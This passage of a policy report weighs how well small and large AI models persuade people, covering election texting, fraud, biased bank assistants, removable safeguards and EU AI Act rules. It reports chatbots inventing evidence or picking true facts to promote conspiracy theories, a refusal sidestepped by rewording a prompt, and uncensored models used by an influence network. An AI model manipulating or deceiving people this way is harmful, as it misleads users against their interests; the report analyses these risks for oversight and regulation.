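None of these figures accounts for persuasive effects fading over time. The second row uses the ratio of the small Llama's effect, without persuasion training, to that of the largest Llama in the British experiments, and assumes that switching falls in proportion. The campaign wins 270 fewer votes with the small model, but raising the reply rate from 1.7% to about 2.8% would make up the difference. To match the assistant in the third row, the texting bot would have to convert 59% of the people who reply, far more than any experiment has achieved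 on a choice between candidates.

The estimate of 10,000 for the assistant depends on generous assumptions. The rate of 1 in 100 matches Kalla's result for stealth persuasion, but that result concerned a policy rather than a candidate, and the true effect may be zero. The assistant's owner would also have to push everyone in the same direction without users or journalists noticing, and people use assistants from several competing companies. If only 8% of users discussed the election with the assistant, it would do little better than the texting bot.

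A narrow system can have a captive audience too, and outside politics its effect may not need to last. Suppose a bank has a million customers and 2% ask its assistant for help choosing a savings plan. In the experiment by Greubel and colleagues, a chatbot promoting the worse provider reduced the share of people choosing the better one by 29.3 percentage points. If real customers were as easy to influence, the assistant would lead about 5,900 of the 20,000 who asked to choose a worse plan. A small model half as persuasive would still mislead about 2,900, more than four times as many people as the texting bot persuaded.

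## Which safeguards apply to narrow systems

Several organizations can act against a texting bot that lies about free buses. The developer can train the model to refuse, the company that runs the model can close the campaign's account, the phone network can block the texts, and an election office can warn voters in advance.

| Where the safeguard acts | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| In the model | Refusing to argue for a false claim | Whoever controls the model's weights and instructions |
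| At the host | Closing a propagandist's account | The company running the model |
| On the platform | Removing fake accounts | The service carrying the message |
| With the listener | A warning before the chat | Anyone who can reach the listener first |

A campaign that runs a small open-weight model on its own computers controls both the model and the hosting, so it can ignore the first two safeguards.

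At least one influence operation probably does this already. According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the Russian network CopyCop created over 300 websites in 2025, most of them posing as local news outlets. It probably uses "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 to rewrite real news stories for these sites. These versions have 8 billion parameters, the same as the small Llama in the British experiments. The evidence is indirect. The man who very likely runs the sites has spoken of using an uncensored Llama, and a script for running local models appeared on screen in one of his interviews.

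CopyCop's stories often reach level 3 or 4 on the Breakout Scale, higher than any operation in OpenAI's first report reached. But much of that reach comes from faked videos and friendly influencers, so that reach is poor evidence that the small model persuades anyone.

### In the model

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that tested several safeguards with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. They rated the theory again after chatting with a model that argued for or against it. Except in the study that required accuracy, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence.

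| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o as OpenAI supplied it | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with orders to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o raised belief in the theory about as readily as it lowered it, and OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. The study had no control group without persuasion, but in earlier studies an unrelated chat had left such beliefs almost unchanged.

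Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the harmful effect by about two thirds and left the beneficial one roughly intact. In about 15% of conversations, the model stopped promoting the theory, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing against it. When it continued promoting the theory, it still had 64% of the standard model's effect, although only 5.9% of its supporting claims were false. It could mislead people by choosing true facts that pointed to a false conclusion, which someone checking claims one by one would miss. This study is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers didn't preregister it and compared its results with those of separately recruited participants.

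GPT-5.2, which is not in the table, usually refused to promote conspiracy theories when instructed to. It argued for the theory in 21.4% of conversations, argued against it in 62.5% and declined outright in 15.6%. Among people who talked to it under these instructions, belief in the theory fell by 14 points. So a developer can build in strong protection, but the developers of Claude, Gemini and Grok had not done so.

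Both protections depend on whoever controls the model. The instruction to be accurate is in the system prompt, so the operator can delete it. Refusals are harder to remove because they come from training, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that motivated people can train them away far more easily in open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and reports that thousands of open-weight text models with disabled safeguards already exist.

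Developers could instead try to stop a model from learning to persuade. Casper and colleagues report that leaving material out of the training data can limit technical knowledge, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, but works less well for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. This approach seems poorly suited to persuasion, because a model that can explain the case for free buses already has most of what it needs to argue for them.

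Refusals are also an imprecise safeguard in ordinary politics, where most persuasion is legitimate. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports that in trial runs for a British experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra refused 5 out of 10 times to argue for a flat tax that would raise taxes for people on lower incomes. When the researchers changed the wording to say that "some" of these people "may" pay more, the model complied every time.

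An instruction to be accurate might be a weaker safeguard with a small model, even if the operator is honest. GPT-4o could evidently distinguish most true claims from false ones when its prompt required accuracy. A small model might follow the same instruction badly because it can't distinguish them as well, though Costello and colleagues didn't test one.

### At the host

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and act on it. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI describes banning a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The company also reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).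 But a refusal or a ban may only send the user to another model. OpenAI acknowledges in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that people running influence campaigns may use different companies' models at different stages of their work.

These safeguards don't work on a model that someone runs at home. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm. OpenAI could withdraw that update, but it can't recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download over 3 million times a month.

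The host of a model still has some power over a private system that relies on it, as the small Llama relied on a hosted model for its reward model. But the host would struggle to stop a campaign from using a frontier model just once, to write its brief, because a request for facts about bus fares looks harmless.

### On the platform

Social networks and phone companies can act against a message whichever model wrote it, but they can't rely on recognising AI text. Model hosts can add watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a model's output. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can omit or remove these marks.

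The behaviour of the accounts and websites is a better guide than the text. Recorded Future traced CopyCop's sites through shared servers, domain names registered in batches, and at least 43 throwaway email addresses. It also found two influencers who had posted the same script, word for word, within 20 minutes of each other. This evidence would have exposed the network even if people had written every article.

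Finding a network doesn't stop it, however. CopyCop has grown since Recorded Future first exposed it in May 2024. It now copies its sites onto one another's addresses so that their content stays online if someone takes one down. The report doesn't measure how many fewer people read the sites because they were exposed, so the benefit of exposing them is uncertain.

Platforms offer no protection against a bank's own assistant, since the bank owns the app.

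### With the listener

Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to ensure users know they are talking to an AI. Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to have little effect on how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly assigned readers to be told that an expert AI had written it, that a human expert had, or nothing.

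Support rose by 9.74 points on average. Readers who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than readers who saw no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96), although 94.6% of those who saw the label believed it. They moved 1.04 points less than readers who thought a human had written the message. Both differences could be due to chance.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label and a much fuller disclosure in chatbot conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The researchers had chosen policies on which AI had been fairly persuasive in the earlier British experiments. For the fuller disclosure, they told participants that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and to hide that goal. They also named the position it would argue for and quoted its instructions.

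| What people saw | Average rise in support (points) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, persuasive intent and instructions | 6.3 |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the label failed because people already knew they had talked to an AI, as 98% or 99% did in every group. But this can't explain the result for written messages. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, only 31% of the people who saw no label thought an AI was the author, so the label gave many readers new information and still made no difference.

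A better explanation may be that knowing who wrote an argument gives people little reason to doubt it. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that a factual case seems credible whoever wrote it. But readers who learn that the writer chose its facts to persuade them have a reason to wonder what it left out. People who saw the fuller disclosure did report arguing back more in their heads. They didn't become significantly angrier, and they stayed in the conversation slightly longer than the group without a disclosure.

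The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered. The notice told people that the chatbot had been ordered to hide its goal, which may have made it look dishonest, and a notice without that detail might do less. Some people may also have reported a smaller change because they didn't want to seem gullible. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people could get used to such notices and stop paying attention to them.

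Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning about language models in general rather than a particular chatbot. It takes a few seconds to read and explains that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. In two studies, 3,208 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about housing or to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions.

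Across both studies, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1%, with an interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. That is only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with nearly 7 for the British disclosure. The general warning alone reduced the change by 45.9%. In the second study, some people also learned which side the model would take, but this made no significant difference. People's trust in AI didn't fall significantly either. The paper has not yet passed peer review.

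### Warnings about purchases

These results may not apply to shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people used either a search page or a chatbot to choose an e-book to receive. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored".

| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% |
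| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| By a chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% |
| By the same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| By a chatbot with orders to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Based on the reported standard errors, the true drop could be as large as about 12 points, still only a third of the chatbot's lead over the search page. Disclosure also made little difference in the savings-plan experiment by Greubel and colleagues.

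People may have resisted less because they had no opinion to defend, as with the unfamiliar funds. The stakes were also low, and because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, readers had little reason to think those books were worse than the others.

### When the operator won't disclose

In the British trial, an honest disclosure halved the campaign's persuasive effect, made people rate its methods as less acceptable and increased support for penalties against it. An unscrupulous operator therefore won't disclose, and most people won't notice. Only 14.6% of those who talked to the bookselling chatbot that hid its bias reported any. Hiding the bias made that chatbot less persuasive, but it still sold sponsored books at nearly twice the rate of the search page.

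Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosure of intent should be compulsory and open to audit. That could work for a bank or a registered political party, even one with a small, private model, because regulators can find and penalize it, but it wouldn't work for a covert operation such as CopyCop.

This objection applies least to the general warning, which doesn't need the operator's help. A school or a phone maker could deliver it without knowing which chatbots are biased. However, Orchinik and Rand showed the warning just before the conversation, and a lesson given months earlier might have much less effect. The warning could also make people resist accurate chatbots, including those that talk them out of conspiracy theories. The researchers say this needs further study.

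Correction can also work without the operator's consent. After the conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have lied to them and had GPT-4o rebut the false claims. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended about 6 points lower than at the start. But the correction came within minutes, from a model that had the whole conversation and the persuader's instructions. When a private bot texts a voter, only the voter and the operator have the conversation. The voter could paste it into another assistant to check it, but would first have to suspect that the bot was misleading them.

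Most of these safeguards are designed for persuasion through words. The system in the squares game influenced people only by timing their rewards, so a system like it makes no claims to correct and gets no requests to refuse. A shop that timed its discounts in the same way could still label each one truthfully. Someone outside the company would have to compare the offers that different customers received to find out what the shop was doing.

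## How much capability harm requires

Many rules for AI apply only to the largest or most capable models. A developer whose model took more than a set amount of compute to train has extra duties, and the developer of a smaller model does not. If small systems can persuade people well enough to do harm, these rules leave a gap. The argument has four steps:

1. A small model trained to persuade can change people's minds about as well as a much larger general-purpose model.
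2. Many people and organisations can get hold of such a model.
3. Persuasion at that level can do serious harm.
4. So rules that depend on a model's scale or general capability miss part of the risk.

### Small systems don't need to be the best

Qwen1.5-72B-chat, an open-weight model that Hackenburg and colleagues tested as Alibaba supplied it, moved people 8.7 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training Qwen took about a thirtieth of the compute. The usual evidence that small models can be as persuasive as larger ones is an 8-billion-parameter Llama that matched the same version of GPT-4o. The usual objection is that a retrained GPT-4o selected the Llama's replies, which does not apply to the Qwen result.

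A better objection is that both models matched only an older version of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was about 3 points more persuasive, which is evidence against the claim that small models persuade as well as the best large models available at the same time.

A model doesn't need to match the most persuasive models to cause harm. Without any persuasion training, the small Llama had about half the effect of the March 2025 GPT-4o on political opinions. Whether that is enough to cause harm depends on what someone wants to do with it.

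### Who gains from having one

Running a model mainly requires enough memory to hold its parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. People often compress parameters to half a byte each, which reduces the total to 4 gigabytes, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Compressed the same way, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model takes up 36 gigabytes and needs an expensive desktop computer. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, takes up about 200 gigabytes and needs several data-centre processors.

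A good reward model is harder to get, but somebody only has to pay the roughly $170,000 for training conversations once. If they publish the model's weights, anyone can download them for free.

Many people could have a small persuasive model, but most have no use for one because they can already rent a frontier model for a few dollars. Frontier models are more persuasive, and several leading ones argued for conspiracy theories when researchers told them to. A private model is useful mainly to people who expect the host to refuse their requests, ban them or keep evidence against them. That group is far smaller than everyone with a laptop, but it includes fraudsters and covert influence operations.

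AISI wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence of anyone using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously on a large scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the use of AI for manipulation as real but not yet widespread. The lack of evidence is less reassuring about private models than about ChatGPT, because no company can look through private models' records.

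### From a changed mind to a harm

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that this much persuasion does serious harm. Most of the experiments measured opinions about public policy, and a person is no worse off if a bot uses accurate arguments to persuade them to support free buses.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm in a manipulative attempt, which tries to bypass a person's reasoning whether or not it works, from the harm in its outcome, when the person acts against their own interests. Researchers can count attempts in a transcript. To study outcomes, they can't ethically cause anyone serious financial harm, so they measure small losses, such as part of a bonus payment, and have to guess how the results carry over to someone's savings. Akbulut and colleagues add that harms too small to matter much to one person could still be large across a society.

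How persuasive a model must be to do harm depends on the harm. A campaign has to change hundreds or thousands of votes to alter an election, while a fraudster needs only one person to make one payment, so the same model might be useless to the campaign but more than good enough for the fraudster. The owner of a popular assistant could profit from influencing users too slightly for any of them to notice.

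The conclusion also depends on the assumption, missing from the four steps, that no other rule covers small systems. The European Union's AI Act is a good test of this assumption because it contains both a compute threshold and a ban on manipulation.

### Compute as a trigger

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law currently presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" behind this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission, *Article 51*).

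| Persuader | Training compute (operations) | Compared with the threshold | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 × 10²³ | 13 times below | about 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replies chosen by a retrained GPT-4o | 7.5 × 10²³ and about 3.8 × 10²⁵ | One model below, one above | about 9 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 times below | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Almost 4 times above | 8.7 |
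| GPT-4o (August 2024) | about 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Almost 4 times above | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | about 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Almost 4 times above | 11.8 |

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations has no special significance for persuasion. Based on the trend for models with identical post-training, a model trained with that much compute would move people about 7.8 points, and one trained with half as much would move them about 7.2.

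The small Llama with its reward model is an awkward case because the extra duties fall on the developer of each model. OpenAI would have them for GPT-4o, but Meta wouldn't have them for the small Llama, and neither would a campaign that merely combined the two. If the campaign replaced GPT-4o with a small reward model of its own, no part of the system would cross the threshold.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the rule, thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Compute probably predicts generality, but it is a poor predictor of persuasiveness among the models that companies release. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't tell whether more compute made those models more persuasive.

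Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem. To catch every model that would move people by 5 points according to the trend, the EU would have to set it at about 3 × 10²³, over 30 times lower, and impose systemic-risk duties on makers of models that run on a laptop. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety warn that even the current threshold may soon catch too many models. In a statement published with the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they had assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the threshold within a few years. They suggest updating it or using measures other than compute.

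The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists what the Commission must consider, including parameter count, compute, and the size or quality of the training data. But the model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A small model built for persuasion might match them only at that task, so designation seems unlikely unless it also had an enormous number of users.

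Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If a model that runs on a laptop can do the same harm by persuasion, the risk arguably isn't specific to advanced models and wouldn't count as systemic even when a frontier model causes it. Evidence that small models are enough therefore weakens the legal case for regulating persuasion through rules on frontier models.

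The 10²⁵ compute threshold isn't a useful filter for persuasion, but it may still be useful for other purposes. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and models above the threshold are more likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

### A ban that applies at any size

Article 5 of the Act bans certain kinds of manipulation by AI, with no compute threshold. The article's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices* (Bundesnetzagentur). The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the ban on manipulation unchanged. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment added two bans from December 2026, on non-consensual sexual images of real people and on child abuse material.

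The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission reads the ban. It covers single-purpose systems, general-purpose systems and open-source systems alike. A case must meet all of these conditions:

- Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
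- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably reducing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Under the European Commission's *Recital 29*, the ban can apply even if nobody intends the harm, and serious damage to someone's financial interests counts as harm. The guidelines also cover systems that learn to manipulate without anyone wanting them to, for example through reinforcement learning. So the ban could apply to a system like the one in the squares game, which learned its own way of steering people, if it cost them their savings instead of a few cents.

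The guidelines also cite a consumer-law ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts someone's decision. The ruling seems relevant to the chatbot that used true facts to promote conspiracy theories, which a regulator would miss if it checked only whether each claim was true.

The ban has large gaps, however. It excludes lawful persuasion, and ordinary advertising isn't banned merely for being persuasive. The main harms it covers are physical, psychological, financial and economic, though under the guidelines wider harm to society can add to them. A voter who switches candidates has usually suffered none of these, so even an election bot that lies might escape the ban. The guidelines also recommend a narrow reading, because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But the guidelines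 aren't binding, and the courts may read the law differently.

So EU law also covers small systems. But to enforce the ban, an authority has to find the operator and show that harm has happened or is likely, while the rules on large models require developers to look for risks before release. A large developer such as OpenAI is also much easier to find than an individual working on a laptop.

### The code of practice and developers' own rules

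Developers of systemic-risk models can voluntarily use the EU's code of practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. The copy on the Future of Life Institute's site lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks these developers must always consider, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A scam against one pensioner would not meet this definition, and the code would not apply to any persuader too small to count as a systemic-risk model.

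Within those limits, the code takes a sensible approach to persuasion. It treats the number of people who use a model, including those who reach it through another company's product, as a source of risk. It also requires testers to match what a wrongdoer could realistically do, such as retraining the model or adding other software. For persuasion, this should mean testing a model after persuasion training and with a reward model choosing its replies. Testing the small Llama without a reward model would have missed about a third of its effect.

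The practical design of such a test is less settled. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that, at its third meeting, the companies' taskforce discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm beyond what would have happened anyway. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments expand on tests the company had already reported for Gemini 3 Pro under this framework.

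In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. The framework covers severe harms, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI judged that persuasion didn't meet its criteria. The company said it would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

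The evidence from elections suggests that OpenAI is right about scale, at least for persuasion on its own. Much of its disagreement with Google DeepMind may be about how bad a harm must be before it deserves a formal threshold. But OpenAI's replacement measures work only while OpenAI runs the model, and Google DeepMind's threshold applies only to Google's models, so neither policy affects a Llama model that someone has retrained and runs on their own computer.

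### What to measure

A system's added effect is a more useful measure of risk than its persuasive effect alone. The added effect is how many more decisions someone could change with the system than with whatever they would otherwise use. Calculating it requires specifying the actor, the audience, the decision and the channel. Akbulut and colleagues used a simple version in their experiments by comparing Gemini with one-sided reading material instead of with nothing.

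How much harm a frontier model adds can depend heavily on what a campaign would otherwise use. If the campaign in the earlier example texted its million voters in the final week, the resulting 17,000 conversations would switch 680 votes with a frontier model or about 410 with a small one. In the contest between humans and AI, professional canvassers had about 54% of AI's effect, so people answering the same texts would switch about 370.

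| What the campaign would otherwise do | Votes switched that way | Added by the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the replies | 0 | +410 |
| Have people answer | about 370 | +40 |
| Use a frontier model | 680 | −270 |

If the campaign has enough staff, the small model mainly saves labour and adds almost no votes. At 14 minutes each, 17,000 conversations would take people almost 4,000 hours and cost about $79,000 at $20 an hour. If the campaign can use a frontier model, the small one wins fewer votes and its only advantage is privacy.

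Neither model is likely to decide many elections. To overturn a lead of 2,000 votes, the campaign would have to persuade just over 1,000 of its opponent's voters to switch, since each switch narrows the lead by two votes. It would have to text about 1.5 million people with the frontier model or 2.5 million with the small one to do this, and few elections are both that large and that close.

### A fraud aimed at one person

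The campaign needs a thousand people to change their votes, but a fraudster can make money from a single success. Fraud also differs from political argument because a victim who thinks a message comes from their bank doesn't need many facts. The evidence on information density is therefore probably of little use for predicting how well a model would do at fraud.

The clearest evidence comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether emails could get 101 people to click a link. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails that human experts wrote for each person got 54%, as did emails from a system that used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to research people online and write to them. The AI would therefore raise the click rate by 42 percentage points for a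 fraudster who would otherwise send generic emails, but would only save time for one who could write as well as the experts. The study measured clicks rather than financial losses, and it didn't test whether a small model could do as well.

Some frauds, such as romance-baiting scams, take weeks of conversation. Criminals build an online relationship with someone and then push them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel et al., 2025) compared a language model with human operators in week-long chats. The model got 46% of people to comply with a request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The researchers also interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam organisations and concluded that these organisations already use language models widely.

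The main change may be in which frauds are worth attempting. An attempt pays if

p × L > c

where p is the chance of success, L is the amount the fraudster would gain and c is the cost of trying. Suppose a scam brings in $2,000 and works on 1% of targets, so each attempt is worth $20 on average. If a person spends five hours on each target at $5 an hour, an attempt costs $25 and the fraud loses money. If a bot does the talking for 10 cents, the fraud makes $19.90 per target.

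A small model half as persuasive would still make $9.90 per target. The fraud would break even if it succeeded with one target in 20,000, or 0.005%. When attempts are cheap, a fraudster needs much less persuasive skill, and people with modest savings become worth targeting. The real break-even rate is higher because the example leaves out the cost of finding victims and moving the stolen money.

Legal bans on manipulation also fit fraud better than other uses, but they probably deter it less. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to pose as a friend or relative, and make clear that criminals can't claim the exemption for private, non-professional use. But fraud was already illegal, and a fine based on turnover is unlikely to deter a gang that hides from the police. Banks can delay suspicious payments without knowing what size of model wrote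 the message.

### An assistant with many daily users

Suppose that over a year, 50 million people ask the same assistant for help choosing a savings plan, and its owner has secretly made it favour a plan that pays the company a commission. If this leads 1 person in 1,000 to choose a worse plan, it affects 50,000 people. "Worse" here means worse than what they would have chosen if the assistant were unbiased, or if they had looked elsewhere.

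An experiment could hardly detect such a small effect. If about half of people would have chosen the worse plan anyway, researchers would need nearly 4 million people in each group for an 80% chance of finding a shift of 0.1 percentage points. All three British experiments together had fewer than 77,000 people. Testing the advice would be much easier than testing its effect on people. For example, researchers could ask the assistant the same question thousands of times and count how often it recommends each plan. An auditor with access to the assistant's instructions could test the advice even more effectively.

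The assistant doesn't have to be very persuasive to do this harm, but it needs an audience. Most people will use an assistant every day only if it is good at many things, so the harm usually requires general capability to attract users. A bank's assistant is an exception because the bank already has customers.

### The case for watching the largest models

One can reasonably argue that frontier models still deserve most of the attention. Their developers have large user bases and may hold years of conversations with each user, though nobody has properly tested whether that history makes persuasion more effective. Frontier models are also better at working without human help.

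That last ability could matter more than skill in argument. In nearly all the experiments, researchers found the participants, chose the topic and started the conversation. A capable agent could do this itself. It could research people, write to each through a suitable channel, drop opening lines that nobody answers and return to a promising target three weeks later. This would increase the number of people it reached and the share who replied, while better arguments mainly increase the effect on people who are already listening. The EU's code lists long-term planning, autonomy and tool use as sources of risk, along with the ability to persuade.

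The argument is plausible but has little evidence behind it. No experiment described here tested an AI running a whole persuasion campaign on real people. Kalla's eight-week experiment, the longest test of a persistent assistant, found almost no effect, though the assistant argued only when its subject came up. A system can also do harm without planning very far ahead, as fraud shows.

Open-weight models also tend to catch up quickly. Meta released Llama-3.1-405B in July 2024, and in the British experiments, with only generic post-training, it was as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 3 points more persuasive. If Llama gained the average 2.3 points from a reward model, it would make up most of that difference. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in general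 capability by about three months on average.

Private operators will therefore probably also get agents that can work on their own, and restricting this ability in frontier models may delay that by only months. But downloading a model's weights doesn't give anyone the developer's users or their past conversations. Rules for the largest assistants can therefore still restrict how developers use that audience and data, even after open-weight models have caught up in everything else.

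Because of this delay, testing a frontier model can give early warning of what private operators will soon be able to do, provided the testers first remove the model's safeguards and train it to persuade, as those operators would.
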